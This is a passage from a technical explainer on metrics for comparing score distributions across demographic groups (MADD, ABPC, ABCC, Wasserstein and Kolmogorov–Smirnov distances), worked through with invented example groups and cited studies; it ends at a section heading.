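The bound holds for exact distributions, but an estimate can violate it. If everyone in one group scores 0.41 and everyone in the other scores 0.59, both groups fall into the bin from 0.4 to 0.6, and MADD is 0 despite a mean gap of 0.18. Smoothing can cause the same problem. Han and colleagues trained a model on the CelebA collection of face photographs to predict whether human labelers had marked a face as attractive. In one comparison the mean gap was 0.441, so the true ABPC must be at least 0.882, but their estimate was 0.467. This is probably because the bell curves placed over scores near 0 or 1 extend beyond the ends of the scale, where the code doesn't measure area.

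### Sufficiency and fidelity

Han and colleagues argue that a good measure of independence should meet two criteria. Sufficiency means that the metric is 0 when the scores are independent of the sensitive attribute, and only then. (This is unrelated to the fairness criterion of the same name.)

The mean gap fails this test, which they show with an example of eleven people. In one group, four people score 0.4 and one scores 0.9. In the other, all six score 0.5. Both groups have a mean of 0.5, so the mean gap is 0, even though four of the five people in the first group score lower than everyone in the second. The groups have no score in common, so MADD is 2 if the three scores fall in different bins, and someone guessing a person's group from their score would always be right.

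ABPC meets the criterion because the area between two curves is 0 only if the curves coincide, apart from isolated points that don't affect any probability. MADD meets it only in the limit of very narrow bins. With wide bins, MADD can be 0 even if the groups have different scores, for example if one group scores 0.41, the other scores 0.59, and both scores fall in the same bin. With a single bin, it is always 0.

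The other criterion, fidelity, means that the metric's value should accurately reflect the degree of unfairness. Han and colleagues make this precise by requiring that the metric stay the same under any reversible relabelling of the score scale. Suppose a company replaces every score with its square, so that 0.5 becomes 0.25 and 0.9 becomes 0.81. If it also squares its threshold, every applicant gets the same decision as before, so it seems reasonable that the measured unfairness shouldn't change. But the mean gap between A and C rises from 0 to 0.056.

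The $L_1$ distance stays the same when the scores are squared. The people at 0.5 move to 0.25, but they are still 40% of group A and 20% of group C. With continuous scores, stretching part of the scale lowers both density curves there in proportion, so the area between them doesn't change. MADD has this property only if the bins change along with the scores. If the auditor keeps the five equal bins after squaring, the old scores of 0.1 and 0.3 both land in the lowest bin, and the MADD between A and C drops from 0.8 to 0.6.

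The formal fidelity criterion is stronger than the squaring example justifies, since it also covers relabellings that scramble the order of the scores. If 0.7 becomes 0.1, 0.1 becomes 0.3 and 0.3 becomes 0.7 in groups A and B, while 0.5 and 0.9 stay the same, both means become 0.48 and the mean gap disappears, but the $L_1$ distance is still 0.8. This relabelling would change many decisions at any sensible threshold. Jin, Li and Feng (2024), in *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers*, count a metric as meeting the fidelity criterion under a weaker condition. They prove that the largest difference in decision rates at any threshold is unchanged by monotone relabellings, which either preserve the order of the scores, as squaring does, or exactly reverse it. This weaker condition is enough for the company in the example, and it keeps the information about who scores above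 whom.

### Distance and direction

Because the $L_1$ distance is unaffected by relabelling, it cannot depend on how far apart the scores are. If everyone in one group scores 0.50 and everyone in the other scores 0.51, MADD with narrow bins is 2, the same as if the groups scored 0 and 1. Han and colleagues show that ABPC is twice the smallest share of one group's scores that must change for its distribution to match the other's. If every score must change, ABPC is 2, whether each moves by 0.01 or across the entire scale.

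Wider bins help only when both scores happen to fall in the same bin. With ten equal bins, 0.50 and 0.51 are in the same bin and MADD is 0, but 0.49 and 0.51 are in different bins and MADD is 2 again.

Whether this is a serious defect depends on what the scores mean. Devroye recommends the $L_1$ distance for comparing densities, partly because many alternatives change when someone rescales the axis. That argument is strong when the units are arbitrary, as with lengths in meters or feet, but weaker for predicted probabilities, whose units aren't arbitrary. A tutor has no reason to treat students with a 50% and a 51% chance of passing differently, while students with chances of 0% and 100% need very different help. If a model's scores only rank people, and nobody interprets them as probabilities, the order of the scores still matters but their exact spacing matters less.

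MADD doesn't have a direction either, because it has no reference group. A university that reports a MADD of 0.8 for gender has not revealed whether women or men get the higher scores. The signs of the differences would partly show this, but the calculation drops them. Subtracting A's proportions from B's gives −0.1, −0.1, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so B has a smaller share of its members in the three lower bins and a larger share in the two upper ones. Subtracting A's from C's gives 0.2, −0.1, −0.2, −0.1 and 0.2, so C has a larger share at both ends and a smaller share in between. An auditor who publishes these five differences, or plots the two histograms, shows which group has the larger share of its members at each part of the scale.

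## How far scores must move, and the worst threshold

MADD depends on how many scores would have to change for two groups to match, but not on how far those scores would have to move. The area between the two groups' cumulative curves takes this distance into account. Han and colleagues call this area ABCC:

$$\text{ABCC} = \int_0^1 \left| F_0(x) - F_1(x) \right| dx$$

$F_0(x)$ and $F_1(x)$ are the shares of the two groups with a score at or below $x$. For the invented groups, these shares change only at the five scores, so the area consists of four rectangles, each 0.2 wide:

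| Range of $x$ | Group A | Group B | Group C | Gap, A and B | Gap, A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The curves coincide below 0.1 and above 0.9. The gaps add up to 0.9 for A and B and 0.6 for A and C. Multiplying by the width of 0.2 gives an ABCC of 0.18 for A and B and 0.12 for A and C, whereas MADD is 0.8 for both pairs.

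ABCC needs no bins and no smoothing, because an auditor can find the share of a group at or below any score by counting. Its average over all pairs of groups, calculated as for ABPC, is 0.16 for A, B and C. Jiang and colleagues add up the pairs instead, which gives 0.48 here and can give more than 1 when there are many groups.

### Moving one group's scores onto the other's

The same area is also the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that one group's scores must move to reproduce the other group's distribution. In symbols, $T$ is a rule that moves each score $x$ to a new score $T(x)$, and the minimum is over all rules that turn the first distribution into the second:

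$$W_1 = \min_{T} \int_0^1 \left| x - T(x) \right| f_0(x)\, dx$$

We can calculate it for groups A and B by sorting each group's ten scores from lowest to highest and pairing them by rank. A's scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. B's are 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. To match B, nine of A's scores must rise by 0.2 and the highest stays the same, for a total distance of 1.8 and an average of 0.18. To match C, three of A's scores must fall by 0.2, three must rise by 0.2 and four stay the same, for an average distance of 0.12.

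Pairing by rank always achieves the minimum, but other ways of moving the scores can tie with it. Only four members of A need new scores to match B. One could go from 0.1 to 0.7, one from 0.3 to 0.7, and two from 0.5 to 0.9, for a total of 1.8, the same as pairing by rank. MADD reflects how many people move, and the Wasserstein distance reflects the total distance they move.

Jiang and colleagues prove that this distance equals two other quantities that describe decisions. One is the gap in decision rates averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. At a threshold $t$, the decision rates differ by $|F_0(t) - F_1(t)|$, the vertical gap between the cumulative curves. Because the thresholds span an interval of length 1, the average gap equals the area between the curves.

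The other quantity is the smallest expected share of decisions that change when one distribution is moved onto the other. A student whose score rises from 0.5 to 0.7 gets a different decision only if the threshold lies between those two scores, which is true of one fifth of all thresholds. In general, the chance that a decision changes equals the distance the score moves, so the expected share of changed decisions equals the average distance that scores move.

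The average distance moved and the average decision-rate gap are equal because both are the area between the same two curves. The height of that area at a given threshold is the difference in decision rates. Its width at a given rank, such as the median, is the difference between the two groups' scores. Adding up thin vertical strips gives the same total area as adding up thin horizontal ones.

If a university drew its threshold at random, evenly from the whole scale, the decision rates of A and B would differ by 0.18 on average. Moving A's scores to match B's would then change an average of 18% of the decisions about A's members, and no other way of matching the distributions would change fewer. But at a fixed threshold of 0.6, the same move would change 40% of those decisions.

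Averaging is one of several ways to combine the differences at each rank. According to *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026), the Wasserstein-2 distance takes their root mean square, which gives large differences more weight, and the Wasserstein-infinity distance takes the largest difference, which no rank can exceed. The average, Wasserstein-2 and Wasserstein-infinity distances are 0.18, 0.19 and 0.2 for A and B, and 0.12, 0.15 and 0.2 for A and C. The two pairs look equally far apart when measured by the largest difference alone.

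### The largest gap at any threshold

People who receive a decision face one threshold, not the average of all of them. The largest cumulative gap is the difference in decision rates at the threshold where it is greatest:

$$\max_{t \in [0,1]} \left| F_0(t) - F_1(t) \right|$$

The largest gap between A and B is 0.4, at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7. For A and C it is 0.2, at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.3 and between 0.7 and 0.9. This largest gap is called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, and *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) uses it to measure disparity in its experiments. Jin and colleagues call it MCDP, short for "Maximal Cumulative ratio Disparity along varying Predictions' neighborhood".

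Jin and colleagues wanted a worst-case measure because an average over thresholds can hide a large gap at some of them. Their example uses the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with women and men as the groups. They compared a model trained with FairMixup, an existing method for reducing disparities, with one they trained to reduce the largest gap. FairMixup had the smaller area, 0.0659 against 0.0724, but a larger maximum gap, 0.2399 against 0.1362. An auditor who looked only at the area would prefer the FairMixup model, even though its decision rates for women and men differ by 24 percentage points at the worst threshold.

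The two models in this example are single cases. Averaged over five runs on the same data, the method of Jin and colleagues had both a smaller area than FairMixup (0.061 against 0.073) and a smaller maximum gap (0.115 against 0.249), so the two metrics agreed. They disagreed when FairMixup was compared with a simpler method that penalizes the mean gap during training. FairMixup had the smaller area (0.073 against 0.090) but the larger maximum gap (0.249 against 0.224).

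A small maximum gap is a stronger guarantee than a small area. If the largest gap is 0.05, the decision rates differ by at most 0.05 at every threshold, and the area is also at most 0.05 because it is the average gap across thresholds. By contrast, if everyone in one group scores 0.50 and everyone in the other scores 0.51, the area is only 0.01, but a threshold of 0.505 gives decision rates of 0 and 1.

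The same example shows the weakness of the maximum, which ignores how many thresholds produce the gap. Here the maximum is 1, the highest possible value, because of a range of thresholds only 0.01 wide. An institution that chooses its threshold without regard to the groups is unlikely to pick one in that range, but somebody who wants to exclude one group and can choose the threshold freely can pick one there however narrow the range is.

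These guarantees also assume a yes-or-no decision based on one score. A model with three or more classes usually computes a score for each class and chooses the highest. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) points out that matching the groups' score distributions for each class separately does not guarantee equal decisions, because the choice depends on how each person's scores compare with one another.

### Ignoring very narrow gaps

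Jin and colleagues found that a narrow spike can determine the maximum gap in real data too. They trained a FairMixup model on records from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns to predict whether a client would subscribe to a deposit, and compared clients over 25 with younger ones. The largest gap, 0.118, occurred near a score of 0.02, where the model had placed many clients. Both cumulative curves climb steeply at such a point, so if one group's scores are even slightly lower, its curve climbs first and creates a tall, narrow gap.

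To reduce the influence of such spikes, they added a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\text{MCDP}(\epsilon) = \max_{t \in [0,1]} \ \min_{s:\, |s-t| \leq \epsilon} \left| F_0(s) - F_1(s) \right|$$

MCDP($\epsilon$) is calculated by finding the smallest gap within $\epsilon$ of each threshold $t$, then taking the largest of these smallest gaps. This is the largest gap an institution could still face if it shifted its threshold by up to $\epsilon$ to wherever the gap is smallest. When $\epsilon$ is 0, the threshold cannot shift, so MCDP(0) is the ordinary largest cumulative gap.

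For A and B, the gap of 0.4 extends over a range of thresholds 0.2 wide. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, an institution at a threshold of 0.6 can consider only thresholds from 0.55 to 0.65, where the gap is 0.4 throughout, so MCDP(0.05) is still 0.4. With $\epsilon = 0.15$, it can always reach a threshold outside the 0.2-wide range, so MCDP(0.15) falls to 0.2. Jin and colleagues prove that increasing $\epsilon$ never raises the value.

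A value of zero guarantees independence only when $\epsilon$ is 0, when it means that the groups' cumulative curves coincide at every threshold. If everyone in one group scores 0.50 and everyone in the other scores 0.51, the decision rates differ only for thresholds between those scores. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, every threshold is within 0.01 of one where the rates are equal, so MCDP(0.01) is 0 although the groups have no score in common.

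However, a positive $\epsilon$ can hide only a limited difference. Jin and colleagues prove that, if the gap has no sudden jumps, the area has an upper bound that depends on MCDP($\epsilon$), $\epsilon$ and how steeply the gap can rise. If MCDP($\epsilon$) is 0, the bound puts the area below $2\epsilon$, so a result of zero with $\epsilon = 0.01$ means the decision rates differ by less than 0.02 on average over all thresholds.

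Choosing $\epsilon$ is harder. On the Adult data, the ranking of several training methods changed as $\epsilon$ rose from 0.05 to 0.1, and Jin and colleagues recommend reporting results for several values of $\epsilon$. The spike in the bank data could also be harmful. A bank that could contact clients very cheaply might contact everyone with at least a 2% chance of subscribing, and the gap of 0.118 occurs at that threshold. A tolerance makes sense if the institution is free to move its threshold, or if nobody would choose a threshold so close to the spike. Otherwise the auditor should report MCDP(0) and the threshold at which it occurs.

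### Comparing the three distances

The density distance (MADD or ABPC), the area and the largest gap respond differently to the same change in scores:

| | Density distance | Area (ABCC) | Largest cumulative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Twice the smallest share of a group whose scores must change | Average distance scores must move, and average gap in decision rates | Gap in decision rates at the worst threshold |
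| Range | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Everyone in one group at 0.50, everyone in the other at 0.51 | 2 | 0.01 | 1 |
| New scale that keeps the order of the scores | No change, if any bins change with the scale | Can change | No change |
| Groups A and B | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.4 |
| Groups A and C | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.2 |

The area is at most the largest gap, which is at most half the density distance. Apart from estimation error, all three are 0 only if the distributions are identical.

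Only the area is always small when scores differ slightly. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) requires this of a good metric. If everyone in one group has the same score and everyone in another group has a second score, the distance between the groups should approach zero as the two scores approach each other. The density distance and the largest gap fail this requirement. The largest gap behaves better when scores within a group are more spread out. For instance, if a group's density is never above 5, raising everyone's score by 0.01 can change the share above any threshold by at most 0.05.

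The area has the opposite weakness, since it depends on the scale of the scores. Squaring every score, for example, raises the area between A and B from 0.18 to 0.20. Suppose a company instead replaces the five scores with 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The ranking of people doesn't change, and the company can reproduce any earlier set of decisions by adjusting the threshold. But the area falls to 0.009, a twentieth of its original value, while the largest gap remains 0.4.

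*Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, 2023) warns that a company could do this deliberately, by stretching the parts of the scale with small gaps and shrinking those with large ones. Calibrated scores would no longer be calibrated after such a change, so an auditor could notice it, but only with outcome labels.

### Which thresholds should count

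Becker and colleagues, who work at the German credit bureau SCHUFA, remove the dependence on the scale by giving more weight to thresholds where more people have scores. They use the score of a person drawn at random from the whole population as the threshold, instead of drawing it evenly from 0 to 1, and give the positive decision to everyone who scores higher. Their standardized measure is the expected gap in decision rates between the groups. It depends only on the ranking, so squaring or squeezing the scores has no effect. For A and B, with equal group sizes, the gap is 0.215, and for A and C it is 0.115.

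The way thresholds are weighted can change the conclusion. Becker and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the Adult data and compared women and men with the same label. With evenly weighted thresholds, the average gap was larger among people who earned more than $50,000 (0.161) than among those who earned less (0.118). With thresholds weighted by population, the gap was smaller among the higher earners (0.107) than among the lower earners (0.164). Most people in this dataset have low scores, so the population weights emphasize gaps at the low end of the scale. These comparisons use labels, but the weights matter in the same way when an auditor compares all women with all men.

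They also split the average into two parts, according to which group has the higher decision rate. This restores some of the information about direction that absolute values remove. For A and B, the whole average comes from thresholds at which B has the higher rate. For A and C, half comes from high thresholds, where C's rate is higher, and half from low ones, where A's is.

Population weights also have a drawback, because they depend on the relative sizes of the groups. If nine tenths of the people were in group A and one tenth in group B, the standardized measure would be 0.243 instead of 0.215, even though neither group's scores had changed. An institution's thresholds also need not follow the distribution of scores in the population. For example, an employer that interviews only the top 2% of applicants has a threshold above the typical applicant's score.

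An even average over all thresholds makes most sense when nobody knows how people will use the scores. Becker and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending whose developer does not make the decisions based on its scores. They also mention loans whose price depends on the risk score, where there may be no threshold. If a lender raises the interest rate by one percentage point for every 0.1 of risk, an area of 0.18 means that the rates paid by people at the same rank in the two groups differ by 1.8 percentage points on average.

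The even average can badly mislead an institution that uses only a narrow range of thresholds. The average gap is 0.18 for A and B and 0.12 for A and C. Between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, however, the gap is 0.4 for A and B and 0.1 for A and C, and between 0.7 and 0.9 it is 0.2 for both pairs.

De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-centric fairness*, therefore measure the area only over the thresholds that an institution might use. They consider companies that give special offers to customers who seem likely to leave. The budget limits the number of offers, so the company contacts only customers with high scores. Their version of ABCC starts at the lowest plausible threshold $\tau$ instead of at 0:

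$$\text{ABCC}_\tau = \int_\tau^1 \left| F_0(x) - F_1(x) \right| dx$$

They argue that requiring equality over the whole scale can make predictions worse for no practical benefit. They also do not think European Union law requires fairness for every possible output of a model. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) takes a similar approach with labels, comparing groups' error rates only at the points on the scale that matter for the intended use, such as those where a bank would accept the error rates.

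The restricted area is no longer an average, so a small value doesn't necessarily mean the gaps are small. For A and B with $\tau = 0.8$, the area is only 0.02, even though the decision rates differ by 0.2 at every threshold from 0.8 up to 0.9. Most of the reduction comes from the shorter range. Dividing the area by the length of the range, 0.2, gives an average gap of 0.1. The largest gap within the range, 0.2, is also useful.

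Restricting the range also relies on the institution's forecast of which thresholds it will use. *findr* (2026), which concerns credit scoring, compares whole score distributions because a correction made for one threshold may stop working when the threshold changes. A range is safer than a single threshold, but it can fail in the same way if the institution later uses a threshold outside it. Suppose a company expects to use only thresholds above 0.7, and its auditor finds that the largest gap in that range is 0.2 both between A and B and between A and C. If a bigger budget later lets the company lower its threshold to 0.6, the gap there is 0.4 between A and B and 0.1 between A and C.

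## Telling a difference in means from a difference in shape

Groups B and C both have a MADD of 0.8 when compared with group A, but B's scores are higher on average, while C's have the same average as A's and are more spread out. A university that knows only the MADD cannot tell which kind of difference it has found. An auditor who finds a higher average should ask whether that group really does better, while one who finds a wider spread should ask why the model separates that group's members more sharply than the other's.

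### Two patterns in a plot

Verger and colleagues recommend plotting the two groups' scores as well as calculating MADD, and they look for two patterns in the plots. The first, "unequal treatment", is a gap between the groups' mean scores, which they interpret as the model favoring the group with the higher mean and penalizing the other. The second, "stereotypical judgement", is a difference in "local amplitudes", the heights of the two curves over the same part of the scale. They illustrate it with a group whose curve has a tall, narrow peak because the model gives many members the same score. A poster by Verger (2023) lists the search for these patterns as qualitative analysis and the calculation of MADD as quantitative.

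The mean predicted probabilities of groups A and B are 0.18 apart, which shows unequal treatment. Groups A and C have the same mean, so their MADD comes entirely from the different shapes of their distributions. C has three times as many members as A at 0.1 and at 0.9, and half as many at 0.5.

However, the two definitions overlap. MADD is a sum of differences in local height, so any two groups with a MADD above 0 differ in height in at least one bin. A and B, for example, differ in all five. Taken literally, the short definition of stereotypical judgement would therefore also apply to every case of unequal treatment.

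Verger and colleagues also describe stereotypical judgement more narrowly, as "repetitive and invariant" judgement of a group's members. One simple measure of repetition is the chance that two randomly chosen members of a large group have the same score, which is 26% in group A, 30% in B and 24% in C. B, which seemed to illustrate unequal treatment, has the most repetition. Two groups can thus differ in shape without differing much in how often the model repeats a score.

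Plots can also make it hard to judge how often scores repeat. Verger and colleagues drew their histograms with steps of 0.1 for readability, although they calculated MADD with steps of 0.01, so a single tall bar could contain ten different rounded scores. They also smoothed the curves with Scott's rule, which applies more smoothing to smaller groups. If two groups contain 8.8% and 91.2% of students and their scores have the same standard deviation, the rule smooths the smaller group's curve about 1.6 times as widely, so the same narrow peak would look lower and broader there. Counting how many people have each score avoids both problems.

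### Why equal means are not enough

The mean gap is easy to explain, and for some uses it is all that matters. In *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, Li, Park and Dao Duc (2026) test differences in averages because people find them easier to interpret than differences between whole distributions, but they acknowledge that averages can miss some disparities. If a university gives students one hour of tutoring for every 0.1 their score is below 1, the mean gap is enough to calculate the difference in average tutoring time, which is 1.8 hours for groups A and B.

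Most decisions depend on a threshold. A student with a score of 0.7 receives the positive decision at every threshold up to 0.7, which is 70% of all thresholds. A group's mean score is therefore its average rate of positive decisions over all thresholds, and the mean gap is the difference between the two groups' averages. If one group has the higher rate at some thresholds and the other group has it at others, these differences partly cancel in the mean gap.

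Differences between two groups' decision rates can cancel completely when averaged over all thresholds. In the eleven-person example from Han and colleagues, four people in one group score 0.4 and one scores 0.9, while everyone in the other group scores 0.5. The second group's decision rate is higher by 0.8 for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5, and the first group's is higher by 0.2 for thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9. The first range is 0.1 wide and the second is 0.4 wide, so the two differences each contribute 0.08 to the average in opposite directions, and the mean gap is 0.

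Nothing cancels in the Wasserstein-1 distance, because it averages the size of the decision-rate gap regardless of direction. Let $P$ be the area between the cumulative curves where one group is ahead, and $N$ the area where the other group is ahead. The mean gap is the difference between these areas and the Wasserstein-1 distance is their sum:

$$W_1 - \text{mean gap} = (P + N) - |P - N| = 2\min(P, N)$$

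In the eleven-person example, the distance is 0.16, and all of it is excess over the mean gap. For A and B, $P$ is 0.18 and $N$ is 0 because B is ahead or level at every threshold, so the distance equals the mean gap and the excess is 0. For A and C, $P$ and $N$ are both 0.06 because A is ahead at low thresholds and C is ahead at high ones, so the mean gap is 0 and the excess is 0.12.

We suggest applying this calculation to Verger and colleagues' two patterns, though they do not use it themselves. The formula itself has several sources. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* calls the two areas positive and negative bias and proves that their difference is the mean gap, apart from its sign. *The Wasserstein Distance for Mortality Comparisons* (Sauerberg, 2026) derives the excess for ages at death, where the mean is life expectancy.

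Sauerberg also shows why the size of the excess matters more than whether the curves cross. He compared 69,188 pairs of populations and found that the survival curves crossed in 59.8% of them. The reversal was usually very small, so the gap in life expectancy made up nearly all of the distance. Two groups' cumulative score curves can also cross near one end of the scale with almost no effect on the average gap.

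Even when the excess is 0, the mean gap can be much smaller than the gap in decision rates at a particular threshold. In Han and colleagues' four-person example, one group has scores of 0.35 and 0.55, and the other has 0.45 and 0.65. The second group's decision rate is at least as high as the first's at every threshold, so the mean gap and the Wasserstein-1 distance are equal, at 0.1. At a threshold of 0.6, however, the decision rates differ by 0.5.

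Han and colleagues' experiments show what can happen when a developer reduces only the mean gap. The researchers trained neural networks on American census survey data to predict whether someone was employed, and compared women with men. One network had no fairness adjustment, and a second was trained with a penalty on the mean gap. A third used adversarial training, in which another network is trained to predict a person's group from the score and the classifier is trained to make that prediction harder. The table gives averages over ten runs, and the last column is the distance minus the mean gap.

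| Training method | Mean gap | Wasserstein-1 distance | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness adjustment | 0.0673 | 0.0712 | 0.0039 |
| Penalty on the mean gap | 0.0039 | 0.0330 | 0.0291 |
| Adversarial training | 0.0082 | 0.0097 | 0.0015 |

The penalty removed most of the mean gap but increased the excess more than sevenfold. Someone who looked only at the mean gap would prefer the penalized network to the adversarial one, although the adversarial network's score distributions were much closer together. The closer distributions came with lower accuracy, 77.7% compared with 81.6% for the penalized network.

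A penalty on the mean gap does not always create a difference in shape. When Han and colleagues predicted income instead of employment, the same penalty reduced both the mean gap and the distance between the distributions of predicted probabilities for women and men from 0.0797 to 0.0160, so the distance did not measurably exceed the mean gap.

### An exact split of the squared distance

The Wasserstein-2 distance provides a second way to separate means from shape. It also pairs people by rank but squares each movement before averaging. Let $D(u)$ be the difference between the two groups' scores at rank $u$, such as the difference between their medians. The average of $D$ is the difference between the group means. For any set of numbers, the average square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

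$$W_2^2 = \text{average of } D^2 = (\text{mean gap})^2 + \text{variance of } D$$

Nine of A's ten scores must rise by 0.2 to match B's, so the average squared change is 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036. Subtracting the squared difference in means, 0.18² = 0.0324, leaves a remainder of 0.0036. To match C's scores, three of A's must fall by 0.2 and three must rise by 0.2, so the average squared change is 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024. The rises and falls cancel, so the means are equal and the remainder is the full 0.024.

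*Dynamic Clustering of Histogram Data Based on Adaptive Squared Wasserstein Distances* (2011) describes the remainder as the squared distance between the centered distributions, where each group's mean has been subtracted from its scores. The remainder is 0 only if adding the same amount to every score in one group would reproduce the other group's distribution. A and B have a small remainder because no single amount works. A's highest score is already 0.9, the same as B's, but all of A's other scores would have to rise to match B's.

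The remainder itself has two parts. *Basic statistics for probabilistic symbolic variables* (2011) proves the full formula:

$$W_2^2 = (m_0 - m_1)^2 + (\sigma_0 - \sigma_1)^2 + 2\sigma_0\sigma_1(1-\rho)$$

Here $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the group means, and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations, which measure spread. The correlation $\rho$ between the two groups' scores at the same rank is 1 if the distributions match once given the same mean and standard deviation. *Wasserstein Target Diagram for Model Evaluation* (2026) calls the three terms bias, size and shape. "Bias" there refers only to the difference in means, not to fairness. This section's title uses "shape" more broadly, to include differences in spread.

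| | Groups A and B | Groups A and C |
|---|---|---|
| MADD | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Mean gap | 0.18 | 0 |
| Excess over the mean gap | 0 | 0.12 |
| Squared Wasserstein-2 distance | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| Squared mean gap | 0.0324 | 0 |
| Remainder | 0.0036 | 0.024 |
| Part of the remainder from different standard deviations | 0.0009 | 0.0107 |
| Rest of the remainder | 0.0027 | 0.0133 |

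The mean gap accounts for 90% of the squared distance between A and B and none of the distance between A and C. These figures fit the two patterns well, but here too we are the ones applying them to MADD's patterns. The formulas split the Wasserstein distances, and MADD has no comparable split. Lowering all of B's scores by 0.18, so that its mean matches A's, does not reliably isolate the shape part of MADD, because the result depends on the bin width. With five equal bins, MADD falls from 0.8 to 0.2. With bins 0.01 wide, it rises to 2, because B's new scores of 0.12, 0.32, 0.52 and 0.72 no longer coincide with any of A's.

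### When the two measures disagree

The Wasserstein-1 excess depends on whether different groups are ahead at different thresholds, while the Wasserstein-2 remainder depends on how unevenly scores must move, even if they all move in the same direction. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.4, while half of another group scores 0.3 and half scores 0.5. The means are equal, the excess is 0.1 and the remainder is 0.01. If every score in the second group rises by 0.1, the shape of its distribution stays the same, but the group is now ahead or level at every threshold. The excess therefore falls to 0, and the remainder stays at 0.01.

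When the mean gap is large, the excess can therefore fail to reflect a difference in shape. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (Resin, Wolffram and colleagues, 2024) offers an alternative that avoids this problem and still uses the Wasserstein-1 distance. It compares the intervals that contain the middle part of each group's scores. For example, the middle 70% might run from 0.3 to 0.7 in group A, from 0.5 to 0.9 in B and from 0.1 to 0.9 in C. B's interval is as long as A's but lies higher, which counts as a shift. C's extends further than A's at both ends, which counts as a difference in dispersion.

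Repeating this for every percentage from 0 to 100 splits the whole distance into shift and dispersion. For A and B, 0.16 of the 0.18 is an upward shift, and 0.02 is dispersion from B's narrower spread. For A and C, all 0.12 is dispersion. In the example with scores of 0.4 and 0.6, the method counts the whole distance of 0.1 as dispersion, because every interval has one end at 0.4. This result is also debatable, since the group means differ by 0.1.

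Two groups with the same mean and the same spread can still have different distributions. Resin and colleagues construct two distributions that are mirror images. On a scale from 0 to 1, half of the first group's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 and half between 0.4 and 0.6. Half of the second group's scores are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.3 and half between 0.3 and 0.7. Both groups have a mean of 0.35 and the same standard deviation, but their MADD is 0.75 if the bins are narrow enough.

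Half of the predicted probabilities in each of these groups fall within a range only 0.2 wide, so the two distributions have equally tall peaks in different places. Their shapes clearly differ, but there is no reason to call the model's judgement of one group more stereotypical than its judgement of the other.

### Where a peak comes from

Some peaks come from the type of model. A decision tree sorts students by a series of questions and gives the same score to everyone who reaches the same endpoint. A nearest-neighbor model finds the students in the training data most similar to a new student and, in its simplest form, uses the share of them who passed as the score. With five neighbors, only six scores are possible: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Verger and colleagues noticed that both kinds of model produced only a few scores and attributed this to how the models work.

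Such a model can repeat the same few scores in both groups without distinguishing between them. If the groups have the same proportions at each of the six scores, MADD is 0, however tall the bars are. A peak shows a difference between groups only if the other group has a different share of its members at that score. Smoothing makes this harder to see because it spreads a few exact scores into broad peaks. The convergence proof in the follow-up paper on MADD requires smooth densities, so it does not cover a tree with a few endpoints.

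The two measures also disagree when the scores come from a tree. Suppose a tree can give only scores of 0.3 and 0.8, and that 40% of one group and 50% of another receive the higher score. The mean gap and the Wasserstein-1 distance are both 0.05, so the excess is 0. The excess is always 0 with two possible scores, because the group with the larger share at the higher score also has the larger share above every threshold between them. But the squared Wasserstein-2 distance is 0.025, and the squared mean gap accounts for only 0.0025 of that, so 90% of the difference is due to shape by the second measure and none by the first.

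The first answer is more useful here for someone choosing a threshold, because the groups differ only in how many people get the higher score, and the same group has the advantage wherever the threshold falls. The remainder is large because a tenth of the group must move a long way while everyone else keeps the same score.

A peak can also arise because the available features contain little information about one group. Verger and colleagues mention that the features may not capture how students with disabilities engage with course material. Suppose 70% of students pass in each of two groups. In the first, the half who use the online material heavily have a 90% pass rate, and the other half have a 50% pass rate. In the second, many students use the material through other software, and the number of clicks is unrelated to their results. A calibrated model without other useful features would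 give students in the first group a score of 0.9 or 0.5, and everyone in the second group 0.7.

The means are equal, but the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.2, and all of it is excess. If a scholarship requires a score of 0.8, half of the first group qualifies and nobody in the second does. If the university offers extra help to students below 0.6, half of the first group receives it and nobody in the second does. The second group loses out both times, even though its average score is the same and its scores are calibrated. Better features might identify which of its students are likely to pass. Changing the scores without new information could match the first group's distribution, but it could not identify those students.

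The scores would look the same whether every student in the second group really had a 70% chance of passing or a crude model did not use helpful information about them. To tell which is true, the developer has to look for other features that predict results within the group, which requires labels.

Scores that are more spread out in one group can also be accurate. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* simulates a predictor that has the same average in both groups but varies more in one. The same formula relates the predictor to the true chance of the outcome in both groups, so the group with the more variable predictor has more people with very high and very low chances. A perfectly accurate model would give that group more extreme scores. Jin and colleagues illustrate a similar pattern with an invented example, in which men are more often at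 the extremes and women more often in the middle.

### What "treatment" and "stereotype" add

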